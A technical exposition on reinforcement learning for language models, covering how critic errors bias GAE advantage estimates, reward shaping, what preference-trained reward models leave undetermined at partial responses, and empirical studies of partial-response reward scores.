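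At λ = 1, GAE fits this form whatever the critic predicts. The first part is the observed return, whose average is Q by definition, and the second is the critic's prediction at $s_t$, which depends only on the prefix. A badly trained critic therefore makes the gradient noisier but does not bias it. At λ = 0, the first part is $r_t$ plus the critic's prediction at the next prefix, which equals Q only if that prediction is right. For λ between 0 and 1, GAE mixes the two, so errors in the critic's predictions can still introduce some bias.

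Wei and colleagues give their critic a reference solution that the policy cannot see. This meets the condition on $b_t$ and so does not bias the baseline, because once the prefix is known, the reference solution carries no further information about which token the policy will sample. A critic already trained on the current batch fails the condition, because its prediction at $s_t$ may reflect how that response ended. The mean reward of a GRPO group also fails it, because the mean includes the response's own reward. Wei and colleagues show that, before any division by the standard deviation, this only multiplies the expected gradient by 1 − 1/G for a group of G responses and leaves its direction unchanged.

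Schulman and colleagues regard bias as a worse problem than variance, because more samples reduce variance but a biased method can settle on a poor policy even with unlimited samples. In their robot experiments, the bias at λ = 0 was "prohibitively large". For language models, *Le Critique* (2026) goes further and advises against lowering λ in general because of the bias. It uses λ = 1 for both the policy and the critic's targets.

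### A formula for the bias

The 2015 paper has no formula for how large the bias is, but one follows from its definitions in a few lines. Let $\hat V$ be the critic's prediction and

$$e(s) = \hat V(s) - V(s)$$

its error, with $e = 0$ after the last token. At γ = 1, each residual differs from its true counterpart by $e(s_{t+1}) - e(s_t)$. Putting these differences into the GAE sum gives the total error of the estimate:

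$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big(e(s_{t+l+1}) - e(s_{t+l})\big) = -e(s_t) + (1-\lambda)\sum_{l \ge 1} \lambda^{l-1} e(s_{t+l})$$

The error at each later prefix appears twice, once with weight $\lambda^{l-1}$ and once with weight $-\lambda^l$, which leaves $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{l-1}$.

The first term, $-e(s_t)$, depends only on the prefix. It is a baseline and does no harm on average, however large it is. The second term depends on the token the policy wrote, because every later prefix contains that token. Write $B(a)$ for its average over continuations when token a comes next. The gradient at the prefix is then off by

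$$\sum_a \pi(a \mid s_t)\, B(a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s_t)$$

If $B(a)$ is the same for every candidate token, this sum is zero. Schulman and colleagues write that the one-step residual is γ-just only for the true value function. This is slightly too strict, since an offset shared by all candidates doesn't change the gradient either. If $B(a)$ differs between candidates, it acts like a baseline that depends on the action. *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation and Action-Dependent Baselines* (2017) shows that this can bias the gradient, because the term cannot be taken outside the sum over actions and so may not cancel.

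GAE therefore ranks two candidate tokens correctly, on average, when the true difference between their Q values is larger than any opposing difference between their B values. A critic that is 0.2 too high after every candidate still allows a correct ranking, because the error is the same for each, while a critic whose errors never exceed 0.03 can cause a wrong one if those errors differ between candidates. Critics are trained on squared error, which doesn't distinguish shared errors from ones that differ, so a low loss is weak evidence that the advantages are good. Schulman and colleagues left open how the critic's error relates to the error in the policy gradient, and suggested that knowing this might lead to a better training objective for the critic.

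A constant offset in the critic is no longer harmless when one of the candidate tokens is the end-of-sequence token. At λ = 0, the estimate for continuing includes the critic's prediction for the next prefix, while the estimate for stopping uses the final reward instead. A critic that is 0.1 too high at every prefix therefore makes continuing look 0.1 better than stopping, and the policy learns to write needlessly long responses. A critic that is too low has the opposite effect, and at λ = 1 the distortion disappears.

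*A Succinct Summary of Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a case, called compatible function approximation, in which an approximate critic can also give an exact gradient. For a policy with linear features, the critic must be linear in the same features, normalised to average zero at each state, and must minimise the squared error. The critics in PPO for language models are deep networks that predict V, so they do not have this form.

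### Errors that last

How much λ reduces the effect of an error in the value estimates depends on how many successive prefixes the error spans, because the estimate $l$ tokens ahead has weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{l-1}$. At λ = 0.95, an error confined to the next prefix has a weight of 0.05, compared with 1 at λ = 0. If the errors at successive prefixes were independent and equally large, averaging would shrink their typical size to $\sqrt{(1-\lambda)/(1+\lambda)}$ of the original, or 16% at λ = 0.95.

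An error that persists gets no such reduction. If N tokens remain, counting the current one, the critic makes N − 1 predictions between this token and the end. Their weights add up to

$$1 - \lambda^{N-1}$$

At λ = 0.95, this share is 0.37 with 10 tokens left and 0.994 with 100, so in a long response the default setting passes on almost all of a lasting error. Keeping the share to a tenth with 1,000 tokens left would require a λ of about 0.9999. Lasting errors also seem more likely than independent ones, because neighbouring prefixes differ by a single token and a network that misjudges one will probably misjudge the next similarly.

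Discounting reduces the effect of the critic's errors in robot training, but most language-model training doesn't use it. Schulman and colleagues note that the bias of the k-step estimate generally shrinks as k grows, because $\gamma^k$ multiplies the critic's prediction at the end. At γ = 0.99 and k = 100, that factor is 0.37. At γ = 1, it stays at 1 until the response is over, so looking further ahead helps only if the critic is more accurate there. With γ included, the total weight of a lasting error over a long episode is $\gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\gamma\lambda)$. For the settings that worked best on the two-legged robot, this weight is between about 0.50 and 0.89.

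Raising λ with the length of the response keeps the critic's share roughly constant. Wei and colleagues use λ = 1 − 1/(αH), where H is the length and α is a constant. At the first token of a long response, the outcome has a weight of about $e^{-1/\alpha}$ regardless of length. This weight is 0.14 for α = 0.5 and 0.51 for α = 1.5, so a lasting error keeps 86% or 49% of its size, respectively.

### How large the true advantages are

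How accurate a critic must be depends on the size of the differences between Q and V that it has to detect. When a checker returns 0 or 1, basic probability limits how large these differences typically are.

Advantages average to zero at every prefix, so the advantages at different positions are uncorrelated. Their sum is the outcome minus the initial value. The expected sum of their squares therefore equals the variance of the outcome, which is p(1 − p) for a prompt with success rate p and at most 0.25. If a response has T tokens, the root-mean-square advantage is at most $0.5/\sqrt{T}$, or 0.01 for 2,500 tokens.

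A few tokens may carry most of the total. If ten tokens accounted for all of it, each would have an advantage of around 0.16 and the rest would have none. A critic with errors of a few hundredths could find those ten tokens, but its estimates for the other 2,490 would be only error. Li and colleagues believe that only a small part of a reasoning chain usually determines the outcome. If so, the critic's task would be easier than the average suggests.

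An identity from Bayes' rule, which Wang and colleagues derive for pass-or-fail rewards, shows what gives a token a large advantage. Writing a token multiplies the odds of success by the ratio

$$\frac{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{success})}{\Pr(a_t \mid s_t,\ \text{failure})}$$

In the earlier algebra example, the minus sign appears in 31% of the successful continuations and 4.8% of the failed ones, a ratio of 6.5. The odds of success before the sign are 0.58 to 0.42, or 1.38. Multiplying these odds by the ratio gives odds of about 9 to 1 after the sign, which is a success rate of 0.9, as before. A token that is equally common in successes and failures has an advantage of zero.

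The same ratio has less effect when the chance of success is already close to 0 or 1. Li and colleagues approximate the advantage as V(1 − V) times the logarithm of the ratio. A token that is 10% more common in successes than in failures raises a 0.50 chance of success to 0.524, but a 0.95 chance only to 0.954. On prompts that the policy nearly always solves or nearly always fails, the critic must distinguish values that differ by a few thousandths to rank such tokens.

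### Two tokens in the wrong order

Suppose two tokens are equally likely at some prefix, and the policy succeeds with probability 0.51 after the first and 0.49 after the second. The value of the prefix is 0.50, so the advantages are +0.01 and −0.01, which is about the typical size for a response of 2,500 tokens. The critic's estimate for the prefix is correct, but its estimates after the two tokens have errors of −0.03 and +0.03 respectively.

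| | Better token | Worse token |
|---|---|---|
| True value after it | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Critic's error | −0.03 | +0.03 |
| Critic's prediction | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| True advantage | +0.01 | −0.01 |
| Advantage at λ = 0 | −0.02 | +0.02 |

At λ = 0, this critic always ranks the two tokens in the wrong order, even though it is never off by more than three percentage points and would be considered good by most standards. Suppose one parameter z sets the probability of the better token to σ(z). At z = 0, the true slope of expected reward is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.005, but the slope computed from the critic's estimates is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.04) = −0.01, which is twice as large and has the wrong sign. A larger batch makes training more likely to move z in the wrong direction, because it reduces the noise in the gradient without correcting the critic's error.

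At λ = 1 the estimate is correct on average, but each sample is an outcome of 0 or 1, with a standard deviation of about 0.5. With n samples of each token, the standard error of the difference between their average outcomes is $\sqrt{0.5/n}$. Reducing it to 0.01, half the true difference, takes about 5,000 samples of each token. With that many samples, the worse token still has the higher average outcome about 2% of the time.

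The 10,000 samples can come from many prefixes, because the model uses the same parameters for every prompt and PPO can combine evidence from thousands of similar choices. The noise in the estimate for each choice is still very large compared with the signal.

Intermediate values of λ help only if the errors fade. If the errors of −0.03 and +0.03 last until the end of the response, they reduce the estimated difference by 0.06 times $1 - \lambda^{N-1}$, and the two tokens are ranked correctly only when this reduction is less than 0.02. At λ = 0.95, that requires no more than eight tokens left. With 1,000 tokens left, λ has to be at least about 0.9996, where the two tokens are almost tied and the estimate still contains two thirds of the outcome's noise. If the errors affect only the first prediction, λ = 0.95 reduces the estimated difference only from 0.02 to 0.017, so the ranking is correct,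 and the distant outcome adds hardly any noise.

The usual way to trade bias against variance can mislead here. Wei and colleagues give the standard decomposition, in which the expected squared error of a gradient estimate is its squared bias plus its variance divided by the batch size. For the difference between the two tokens, the squared error at λ = 0 is 0.06² = 0.0036 for any number of samples. At λ = 1 it is 0.5/n, which is larger until n reaches about 139. With 100 samples of each token, λ = 0 has the smaller squared error but always puts the tokens in the wrong order, while λ = 1 puts the better token ahead roughly 60% of the time. Wei and colleagues compare estimates by direction instead, on the grounds that common optimisers largely ignore the length of the gradient.

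A single reversal like this one does little harm. At λ = 0, it can happen only when the true difference is smaller than the difference in errors, so a critic whose errors stay within 0.03 cannot reverse the order of two tokens whose true values are more than 0.06 apart. In this example, always choosing the worse token would lower the success rate from 0.50 to 0.49. But the harm can add up, because a response contains thousands of such choices and the critic may make the same mistake at many of them.

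### GAE as reward shaping

The reward-shaping view explains why the critic's accuracy makes no difference to the average gradient at λ = 1 and becomes important below it. For a general function of the state, Φ, called the potential, the shaped reward is

$$\tilde r_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Extra rewards are risky in general. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that earns a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it again and again in place of trying to win. With a potential, whatever the agent gains by entering a state it loses on leaving, apart from the discount, so going back and forth earns nothing. The shaped rewards from step t onwards add up to

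$$\sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l\, \tilde r_{t+l} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \gamma^l\, r_{t+l} - \Phi(s_t)$$

Shaping therefore lowers both Q and V at a prefix by $\Phi(s_t)$, so the advantage does not change. This is true for any potential, including a useless one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that when episodes terminate, the potential must be zero at the end. GAE code meets this requirement by setting the value after the last token to zero.

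GAE is the sum of these shaped rewards, with the critic's prediction as Φ and a discount of γλ per step. At λ = 1, the potentials cancel except at the current prefix. At a lower λ, the steeper discount stops the later potentials from cancelling. The remainder is the sum of errors in the bias formula, plus a part from the true values that averages to zero.

Sources disagree on whether the guarantee holds when the potential changes during training, as a critic does. *Length Value Model* (2026) warns that it no longer applies directly if the potential and the policy change together, whereas *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* cites a proof that it still holds. The disagreement has little effect on the advantages in a PPO batch, because the stored predictions stay fixed for the whole batch. The potentials therefore cancel exactly at λ = 1, even if the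 next batch uses different ones.

With a good potential, the reward immediately after a choice reflects its consequences. *Reward Shaping via Meta-Learning* (2019) proves that when the potential is the value function of the best possible policy, the best action has an expected shaped reward of zero and every other action a negative one. If 0.5 and 0.9 were the best achievable success rates after the plus and minus signs in the algebra example, the shaped rewards would be −0.4 for plus and 0 for minus. GAE aims to use the value function of the current policy, which is 0.58 at that prefix, so the rewards are −0.08 and +0.32, which also differ by 0.4.

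### The response function

Schulman and colleagues define a response function to describe when the effect of an action arrives:

$$\chi(l;\, s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t, a_t] - \mathbb{E}[r_{t+l} \mid s_t]$$

The response function measures how much the choice of $a_t$ changes the expected reward l steps later. The advantage is the sum of these changes, discounted by γ. For a walking robot, much of the response to a movement may come within about a second. When a language model's output gets a single reward at the end, every change before the end is zero. If the algebra solution always finishes 400 tokens after the minus sign, the response to that sign is +0.32 at l = 400 and zero everywhere else. Discounting the raw reward by 0.95 per step would reduce it to almost zero.

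Shaping the rewards with the true value function moves the entire response to l = 0, so the steep discount removes only noise. Schulman and colleagues hope that an approximate value function moves the response closer to l = 0, which would make the discount a reasonable compromise.

This works less well when the critic reacts late. Suppose the sign error in the earlier example cuts the true chance of success from 0.6 to 0.3, and the critic's estimate drops by the same amount forty tokens later. The response of −0.3 then arrives at l = 40. At λ = 0.95 its weight is 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 0.13, so the faulty token's average advantage is −0.04. At λ = 0.99 the average advantage is −0.20. The sign is correct in both cases, but at λ = 0.95 the penalty is only about an eighth of its full size. The tokens just before the critic's drop, which may be perfectly sensible, are penalised more than the faulty token.

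The extreme case is a critic that tells good responses from bad ones but predicts one constant value c throughout each response, a pattern close to what *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) calls value flattening. Its error after each token then cancels that token's advantage exactly, and every residual except the last is zero. With N tokens left, the estimate is

$$\hat A_t = \lambda^{N-1}(R - c)$$

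If all responses have the same length and c depends only on the prompt, the expected gradient for each token has the right direction but is $\lambda^{N-1}$ times its proper size, where N is the number of tokens left, counting the current one. At λ = 0.95, a token with N = 100 receives 0.6% of the update it should. Normalising the advantages does not correct this, because it rescales early and late tokens alike. On average, such a critic does not reverse the order of tokens, unlike one whose predictions move in the wrong direction. Wang and colleagues found that a PPO critic's predicted changes had the right sign only about half the time.

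## What preferences between whole responses leave undetermined

PPO needs a prediction at every prefix, which a critic provides. A reward model also outputs a number at every position of a response, but training it on comparisons between whole responses gives no reason to trust the numbers at earlier positions as substitutes for the critic's predictions, even when the model ranks finished responses very well.

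### The loss uses only the last position

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only the output at the last token of each response, so changing the earlier outputs would not change the loss. The data do not determine the earlier outputs indirectly either, because a finished response normally ends with the end-of-sequence token, and the judges never compared prefixes without that token.

Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Look at Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation*, state this as a theorem: a reward model that minimises the loss on full responses may assign any real number to any partial response. Their proof writes the score of a prefix as a sum of token rewards:

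$$r(y_{1:i} \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{i} r(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Training gives information about the left side only when the response is complete, so a response of T tokens supplies one equation for T unknown token rewards. Responses with the same opening share some unknowns, but the token rewards are still not determined, because one can pick any scores for the prefixes and obtain matching token rewards by subtraction.

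In the extreme case, the reward model scores every incomplete prefix 0 and gives the whole score at the last token. Rashid and colleagues study reward-guided generation, which leaves the language model unchanged and adds a multiple of the reward model's score to the log-probability of each candidate token. With this reward model, every candidate gets the same bonus of zero until the end, so the guidance affects only the last token.

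The theorem describes what the loss permits, but a real network uses the same parameters at every position. A model that has learned to give rude responses a low score may therefore also lower the score as soon as the rude sentence appears. Only measurements can show how often this happens.

### One total, many splits

Preferences between whole responses also leave undetermined how a response's score is divided among its tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, write the Bradley-Terry probability in terms of token rewards, and only the sum for each response enters the formula. If a two-token response has a total of 1 and the response it competes with has a total of 0, the first response's token rewards could be 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, and the probability would be the same.

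| Token rewards | Score after token 1 | Score after token 2 | Probability that a judge prefers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 |

The split (100, −99) fits equally well. A million more comparisons would make the total more precise and leave the split open.

For text, all these splits are related by reward shaping. If two splits give every finished response the same total, the difference between their cumulative rewards at each prefix is a potential, so the true advantages are identical under both. Rafailov and colleagues call such reward functions equivalent and cite a 1999 proof by Ng and colleagues that they have the same optimal policy. *TIS-DPO* (2024) similarly shows that replacing the token rewards with advantages leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, because the replacement subtracts the value of the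 prompt from both responses' totals, which cancels in the comparison.

The ambiguity is therefore harmless if training uses the full return with a baseline. It matters if training uses each token's own reward as the signal, because the split (1, 0) would then reinforce only the first token and (0, 1) only the second. Some methods use a formula that gives one particular split, for example from ratios of token probabilities. That split comes from the formula, since the preferences are consistent with every split.

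V and Q do not have this ambiguity, because the scores of all finished responses, together with the policy's probabilities, determine the expected final score at every prefix. That expected score is hard to compute, though, because the number of possible continuations grows exponentially with length.

### Three meanings of an intermediate score

A number attached to half a response could measure at least three things.

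- **The quality of the text so far.** This looks backward, at whether the steps already written are correct, clear or polite.
- **The expected final score.** This is V, and it looks forward to how the response will turn out.
- **The change in the expected final score.** For text, this is the advantage of the token or step just written, as long as no reward arrives in between.

*OVM, Outcome-supervised Value Models for Planning in Mathematical Reasoning* (2023) distinguishes backward-looking reward models from forward-looking value models. *AgentPRM* (2025) uses "promise" to mean expected future success and "progress" to mean how successive steps relate to each other.

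Suppose a policy has a 0.60 chance of solving an algebra problem, and it writes one of these sentences next:

| Next sentence | Correct? | Expected final score after it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restates the equation | Yes | 0.60 | 0 |
| Makes a valid substitution that the policy rarely manages to finish | Yes | 0.35 | −0.25 |
| Makes an arithmetic slip that the policy usually notices | No | 0.55 | −0.05 |
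| Reaches the right answer by an invalid argument | No | 0.95 | +0.35 |

The valid substitution lowers the expected score more than the arithmetic slip does. The invalid argument is a false positive, which *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) describes as the main weakness of supervision by final answers. In this case, the final score does not match the quality of the text even once the response is complete.

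Process reward models, which score the steps of a response, often mix these meanings. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) argues that such a model should judge whether the current step is correct. But many developers label a step by sampling continuations from it and counting how many reach the right answer. A model trained on those labels learns to predict an expected final score, even if it is called a process reward model.

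The distinction also affects what one can safely add up as a reward. Suppose a two-token response gets a graded score. If the first token is A, the score is 0.9 whatever follows. If it is B, the score is 1 or 0 depending on the second token, and the current policy picks the token that scores 1 only 20% of the time. Rewarding each token with the expected score after it gives 0.9 + 0.9 = 1.8 for a response that starts with A and at most 0.2 + 1 = 1.2 for one that starts with B. Training on these totals favours A, although the best response starts with B.

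Rewarding each token with the change in expected score avoids the problem. If the policy picks A and B equally often, the expected score at the start is 0.55. The changes add up to 0.35 for A and to −0.35 + 0.8 = 0.45 for the best response starting with B. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025) prove in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* that the advantage function of any policy can serve as a step reward without changing which policy is best, whereas a Q-function can lead to a worse policy. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) gives a general condition for step rewards, based on how their cumulative totals rank the possible actions rather than on the scores of isolated steps.

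### The answer depends on who continues

Whether a step is correct does not depend on the policy. The expected final score does, and so does the change in it.

In the earlier algebra example, the policy wrote the better sign, minus, 20% of the time. Suppose training raises that probability to 0.9 and changes nothing else. The value of the prefix rises from 0.58 to 0.86, so the advantage of the minus sign shrinks from +0.32 to +0.04 and that of the plus sign falls from −0.08 to −0.36. If the policy then learns to succeed 95% of the time after a plus, while still succeeding 90% of the time after a minus, plus becomes the better choice, but scores saved from the start of training would still rank minus higher.

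A critic's targets change with the policy, as Lambert notes, but a reward model trained once on a fixed dataset isn't updated as the policy changes. *Efficient Process Reward Modeling via Contrastive Mutual Information* (2026) describes a method that measures progress under a separate reference policy. Jia and colleagues' result implies that using a reference policy doesn't change which policy is best, but the measured progress may differ from the current policy's advantage.

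### Training a reward model on prefixes

Developers can give the earlier outputs a meaning by including them in the loss. Rashid and colleagues let prefixes inherit the label of the whole: if a judge preferred one response to another, the loss treats its first i tokens as preferred to the other's first i tokens, for each length i. With unlimited data and a sufficiently expressive model, they prove that the scores satisfy

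$$\sigma\big(r(p_1) - r(p_2)\big) = \Pr(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2 \mid y_1 \text{ starts with } p_1,\ y_2 \text{ starts with } p_2)$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are prefixes and the probability refers to the preference dataset. The scores therefore measure the chance of winning a comparison, which can rank prefixes differently from the expected final score.

For example, suppose 20% of the responses that start with prefix A score 10 and the rest score 0, while every response that starts with prefix B scores 1. A's expected score is 2 and B's is 1. PPO maximises the expected score, so it should favour A. But a response starting with A beats one starting with B only about 42% of the time, so a model trained on inherited labels would score A 0.34 below B. When final scores vary by much less than 1, the expected score and the score learned from inherited labels nearly agree.

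Besides a large network, the proof assumes that assigning one number to each prefix can match all the win probabilities. If we add a prefix C whose responses always score 0, matching them requires B's number to be 1 above C's and A's to be 0.34 below B's, which puts A's 0.66 above C's. But A's responses beat C's about 60% of the time, which requires a gap of 0.41. No assignment satisfies all three conditions, so training would settle on a compromise.

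*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) keeps the ordinary loss on finished responses and adds two penalties: the squared difference between each intermediate output and the model's own final score, and the squared difference between neighbouring outputs. As with the critic's squared-error loss, the ideal output at a prefix is the expected final score, which is 2 for A and 1 for B. This expectation is over continuations in the training data, so it drifts from the expectation under the policy as PPO changes the policy. Nikulkov still found that PPO reached comparable reward scores when a frozen model of this kind replaced the critic. That result applies to a model trained with the extra penalties and doesn't support reading intermediate scores from an ordinary reward model.

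### Why people cannot easily label tokens

Asking people for the missing scores runs into a different problem with each of the three meanings.

Quality is the easiest to judge, but only for units large enough to be judged on their own. An annotator can say whether a line of algebra is correct, but a comma or the word "the" has no merit apart from its sentence. Nikulkov describes most tokens in a typical response as filler. A step can also be correct and still lead nowhere, or look pointless until a later step uses it. *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) objects more generally that local step scores cannot take into account how a step contributes to long-term success.

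An annotator labelling the expected final score would have to forecast how this policy will continue. A mathematician may see that a proof is one line from completion without knowing whether the model can write that line. The labels also go out of date as the policy improves. Rashid and colleagues note that people find partial responses hard to compare, and that most preference datasets contain no such comparisons.

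Labelling individual tokens also takes more work. A response of 24,000 tokens would need 24,000 labels, whereas a preference dataset needs a single judgement about the whole response. Researchers have collected human labels for steps in mathematics and for faulty passages in other text, but Nikulkov argues that such labour cannot scale to the amount of data used in modern training. Language models can do the labelling instead, but the quality of the labels then depends on the model. Known weaknesses of such models include a bias towards longer answers and sensitivity to the wording of the prompt.

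### The case that one score is enough

Jia and colleagues argue that learning from totals is, statistically, hardly more difficult than learning from step rewards. They fit a step-reward function so that its sum over each recorded response matches the observed total, and then train on the fitted rewards. If $J(\pi)$ is a policy's true expected reward and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ its expected reward under the fitted function, the error is bounded, up to a constant, by

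$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi) - J(\pi)| \lesssim H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C \log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here H is the number of steps, n the number of recorded responses, $|\mathcal{R}|$ the number of candidate reward functions and δ the probability that the bound fails. The coverage coefficient C is the largest ratio of how often the new policy takes an action in a state to how often that action and state appear together in the data. The bound is compatible with the non-uniqueness described earlier because it concerns expected totals, and the individual step rewards may still be wrong.

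The coverage coefficient C can be very large for text. In a maze, many paths lead to the same square, so C can be modest even when the new policy and the data policy give whole paths very different probabilities. In text, the state is the entire prefix and only one path leads to it, so at the last token C compares the probabilities of whole responses. If the new policy gives each token of some 1,000-token response 1.01 times the probability the data policy did, C is at least 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, and the bound requires at least 21,000 times as much data as at C = 1. Guarantees for step rewards typically depend on the same coefficient, so the comparison between the two kinds of supervision still holds, but neither guarantee is very useful when C is this large. The result also assumes that the total reward is a sum over steps. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline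 Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) shows that an outcome which requires every stage to succeed can require exponentially more data even with good coverage.

He, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs*, make a more direct argument about the gradient. Suppose each token has a true but unknown reward and the response's score R is their sum. With γ = 1, the expected score after token $a_t$ is

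$$\mathbb{E}[R \mid s_t, a_t] = \sum_{k<t} r_k + Q(s_t, a_t)$$

The rewards received before $a_t$ depend only on the prefix, so they act as a baseline and do not change the expected gradient. Weighting every token by R therefore gives, on average, the same gradient as using the true token rewards. In the two-token example, the splits (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the second token different rewards, but both sum to 1.

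The mathematics is sound, and it assumes little by treating the score as a sum of token rewards, since any score is such a sum if the last token receives all of it. It assumes more by requiring R to include everything the token rewards would have included. If a true token reward would penalise an invalid step but the checker accepts the answer anyway, the method gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the wrong objective. The extension to PPO also needs either an accurate critic or λ = 1.

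He and colleagues concede that using a single response to estimate the expected score leaves "an apparent margin of error", and the resulting variance can be large. Suppose a response consists of 1,000 independent choices between two equally likely tokens, each with its own parameter. One choice decides whether the chance of success is 0.6 or 0.4, and the other 999 have no effect. The true gradient is 0.05 for the decisive parameter and zero for the rest. If each response is weighted by R − 0.5, where R is 1 for success and 0 for failure, every parameter receives +0.25 or −0.25 from each response, and the variances add up to about 62.5. The squared length of the true gradient is only 0.0025, so about 25,000 responses must be averaged to bring the typical noise down to the size of the signal. With exact advantages, the 999 irrelevant tokens would contribute zero and the decisive one 0.05 every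 time, so a single response would give the true gradient. Tokens in a real model share parameters, which changes the figures, but the irrelevant tokens still add noise.

To lower the variance, He and colleagues subtract the expected score before the token from the expected score after it. The rewards already received cancel, which leaves Q − V, the advantage that GAE tries to estimate. Their proposed algorithm, TRePO, estimates these expectations without a critic by sampling additional continuations from selected positions and interpolating between those positions. With ten positions and eight samples at each, every original response would require 80 additional continuations. They predict that TRePO and a well-trained PPO may outperform methods such as GRPO, but leave the experiments to future work.

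## Measurements of reward models on partial responses

The usual loss does not constrain a reward model's scores for unfinished responses, but the model could still learn sensible ones as a by-product. Nikulkov tested this with seven base models: Qwen3 in six sizes, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. Nikulkov trained each as a standard reward model on 90% of Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K, a public dataset of about 80,000 response pairs, then checked which response in each remaining pair had the higher output, first at the last token and then at the middle token. Guessing would pick the better response half the time.

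| Base model | Correct at last token | Correct at middle token | Typical change in score per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 83.9% | 48.0% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 52.3% | 2.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.3% | 50.4% | 2.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 52.0% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 93.2% | 60.1% | 1.3 |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 60.1% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 51.1% | 3.0 |

The standard models pick the better response in 84% to 94% of pairs at the last token, but in only 48% to 60% at the middle token. With about 8,000 test pairs, sampling noise is only around half a percentage point, so the two largest models have some signal at the middle token, though it is weak.

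The last column gives the root-mean-square change in the reward model's output from one token to the next. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 3 points between two finished responses means a 95% chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring one. The Llama model's output typically changes by that much with every token, including tokens like "the". If PPO used these outputs as the critic's predictions, the TD residuals would be mostly noise.

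Other training methods, on the same data and base models, reach 74% to 89% accuracy at the middle token, so the first half of a response does contain enough information to do better. Nikulkov also trained and tested Llama reward models on every combination of Skywork and two other preference datasets, HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and accuracy at the middle token stayed between 48.9% and 53.8%.

### Studies that found a correlation

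A common way to improve answers without further training is to generate many responses and keep the one with the highest reward. Other researchers have measured partial scores to see whether dropping weak responses early could save computation. This works only if a low score partway through a response predicts a low score at the end.

Sun, Haider and colleagues (2024) proposed such a method in *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection*. They used a Mistral 7B reward model and found a positive correlation between partial and final scores, calculated separately for each of 100 prompts. Qiu, Lu and colleagues (2024) disputed this in *TreeBoN*. They generated responses of up to 192 tokens to a single prompt, scored the first third of each with a LLaMA 7B reward model, and found "barely any correlation" with the final scores. Cutting the text at more natural boundaries helped only slightly.

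One prompt is weak evidence, but Qiu and colleagues also used ordinary reward scores to choose which partial responses to extend. At 192 tokens, GPT-4 preferred the results to those of plain best-of-N selection 51% of the time, about a tie. With token scores derived from a model trained directly on preferences, the figure was 64%.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) reported a much stronger relationship in *InCo-DPO*. They sampled five responses from Llama 3 8B to each prompt in UltraFeedback, then used the reward model ArmoRM to score the first 100 tokens of each response and the whole response. The correlation between the two scores was 0.81. They also found that starting a response with a few tokens from a stronger model raised its final reward. This second result shows only that the opening affects the final reward, since it doesn't involve the reward model's score for the opening.

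*Adaptive Blockwise Search* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025) used 50 prompts from HH-RLHF and divided responses of up to 128 tokens into blocks of 32. The reward model was DeBERTa-v3-large, a small network fine-tuned on human preferences. The correlation between its scores for partial responses and its final scores rose from 0.51 after the first block to 0.97 after the third. Kendall's tau, which measures how consistently two sets of scores order pairs of responses, rose from 0.42 to 0.84. Ignoring ties, this means that about 71% of pairs were in the same order as in the final scores after one block, and 92% after three.

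Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *From Outcomes to Processes*, tested a property they call score consistency, which requires that if one response scores at least as high as another, each of its prefixes also scores at least as high as the other's prefix of the same length. On HH-RLHF, existing reward models gave the higher score to the preferred response's prefix in 57% of pairs after 5 tokens and 60% after 50. These figures are low partly because HH-RLHF labels are hard to predict even from complete responses. Nikulkov's standard model, trained on that dataset, got 72% of its test pairs right at the last token.

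| Study | Reward model | Text scored | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikulkov | Seven standard models | First half | Picks the better response in 48–60% of pairs |
| Sun and colleagues | Mistral 7B | Partial responses, within each of 100 prompts | Positive correlation |
| Qiu and colleagues | LLaMA 7B | First third, one prompt | Barely any correlation |
| *InCo-DPO* | ArmoRM | First 100 tokens | Correlation of 0.81 |
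| Quamar and colleagues | DeBERTa | First 32 to 96 of up to 128 tokens | Correlation rising from 0.51 to 0.97 |
| Xie and colleagues | Several existing models | First 5 to 50 tokens | Picks the preferred response in 57–60% of pairs |

### What could reconcile the results

Part of the disagreement probably comes from mixing prompts. Some prompts get high scores for almost any response, and a prefix can show which kind of prompt it answers without indicating whether this response is better than another. *Poolwise* (2026) found that differences between prompts accounted for 26% to 55% of the variance in reward scores left after removing what it could predict from features of the response. This share was at most 10 percentage points lower than in the raw scores.

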